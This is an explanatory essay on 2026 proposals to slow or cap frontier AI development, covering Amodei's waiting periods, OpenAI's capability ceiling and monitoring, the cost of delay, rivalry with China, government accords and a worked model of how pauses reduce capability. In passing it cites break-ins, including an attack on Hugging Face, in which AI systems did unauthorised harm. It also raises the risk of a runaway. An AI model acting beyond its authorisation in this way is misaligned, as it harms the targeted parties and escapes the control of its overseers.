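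Amodei's waiting period would limit how fast AI progresses, while OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable it can become. Society would set this limit, which corresponds to the ceiling of the logistic curve, and raise it as safeguards improve and people become more capable. A ceiling can stop runaway growth that a waiting period would only delay, but someone has to measure how close AI is to it. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a company would have to show that it could still reliably monitor its model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

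Perplexity mostly reflects pretraining, so it could miss much of what a model gains from later reinforcement learning, tools or working with hundreds of copies of itself. The attack on Hugging Face depended on such abilities. Developers may also be slow to agree on any measure. In October Altman described to his staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that getting all the leading developers to accept one would be difficult.

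### The case against slowing

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits, as Amodei himself stresses. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI were about to prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a slowdown postponed this by a year, about 6 million more people would die.

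That is 0.07 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people. On these invented figures, and counting only people alive today, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. People who think the danger is serious and that delay would reduce it should therefore accept losing large benefits, while those who think delay would not reduce it at all have no reason to give up any.

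Rivalry with China is one reason delay might not help. Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would combine slower progress at home with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against theft of American models.

His own figures show how difficult this would be. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan repost hostile to his plan, he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the United States slowed down for a year or two, its companies would lose that lead unless the chip restrictions lengthened it.

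Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research only as fast as needed to avoid falling behind.

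Others, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, doubt that the danger is close. If they are right, pausing now has the same problem Amodei sees in a pause in 2023, because researchers would be studying systems unlike the ones that eventually matter. The break-ins count against the strongest form of this view because they show that current systems can do unauthorised harm, but they don't show that a runaway is near.

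Some critics worry more about who would control a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow would also protect those companies from competition. Amodei published the second essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares too. A commercial motive is a good reason to prefer rules that outsiders can check, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

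### What governments did

Governments restricted the release of AI models in 2026 but did little about the pace of research. Before the employees' letter appeared, US export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune. A company can still use a model for its own research while it is withheld from customers, though lost sales leave the company with less money for chips.

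On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but the accord is voluntary, and Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* and *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). The accord does not limit the pace of AI development. Auditors could make a later limit easier to enforce, because they would already be inside the companies.

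The United States and China agreed in the same week to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The channel could help each government learn sooner of an accident in the other country. The two governments could also use it to negotiate a slowdown, but neither had offered one.

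The European Union has stronger formal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Because the Act mainly covers models offered on the European market, the Commission could make a reckless release expensive but would have much less influence over a model that an American company used only to build its next one.

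### How much a pause slows the frontier

If capability doubles every D days and the whole frontier stops for d days without ever catching up, its level from then on is

2^(−d/D)

times what it would have been. With a doubling time of four months, or about 122 days, a two-week stop gives 2^(−14/122), or 0.92. The level is therefore about 8 percent lower on any later date.

| Length of stop | Level if capability doubles every 4 months | Level if it doubles every 7 months |
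|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8% lower | 4% lower |
| 6 weeks | 21% lower | 13% lower |
| 90 days | 40% lower | 25% lower |
| 1 year | 88% lower | 70% lower |

Even the large figures measure only a delay. After a year's pause, frontier AI reaches each later level of capability a year late, but capability then doubles as fast as before. A single pause therefore postpones each system without giving people more time to adapt between one system and the next.

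A pause at one company slows the frontier less than the table shows, because the frontier is the best system from any company. Suppose the leading company is one week ahead of its closest rival and stops for two weeks. The rival takes the lead after one week, so the frontier ends up only one week behind its old path, or about 4 percent lower. If the company that stops is not the leader, the frontier stays on its old path. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back, according to Freedom Bunker.

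The pauses were also partial, so the companies could recover some of the lost time. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its six-week pause, and Amodei expects this to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Chips also kept arriving, so the next large run could be bigger than the one it replaced.

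Lasting safeguards may slow a company more than a brief halt does. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If this applied to all of a company's research and its total computing power stayed the same, about 83 percent would be left for research. In the standard model of AI research, with λ at 0.6, progress would then be about 10 percent slower. If capability would otherwise have doubled every four months, it would be 19 percent lower after a year, and the gap would keep growing. The real effect is smaller because OpenAI monitors only part of its computing in this way.

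Waiting periods also add up. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that a runaway would need six more generations of Claude to become dangerous, and calls Anthropic's offer of 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, since people and older models can continue capability research while the newest model is on hold.

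Nobody can yet measure how the pauses of 2026 affected the overall trend. Epoch's capability index rises by about 14 points a year, so two weeks of lost progress is about half a point. If a new leading model appears every two months, each one adds more than two points on average, and a release that came a few weeks early or late for commercial reasons would hide the effect. METR's time horizon can't show the effect either, because its tasks are now too easy for the leading systems. Models released in the autumn may also have gained most of their ability from training that companies finished before pausing.

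Other changes during the same months sped up AI development. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If a company worked at twice its old pace for half a year but stopped completely for six weeks of it, it would still make as much progress in those 26 weeks as it used to make in 40.
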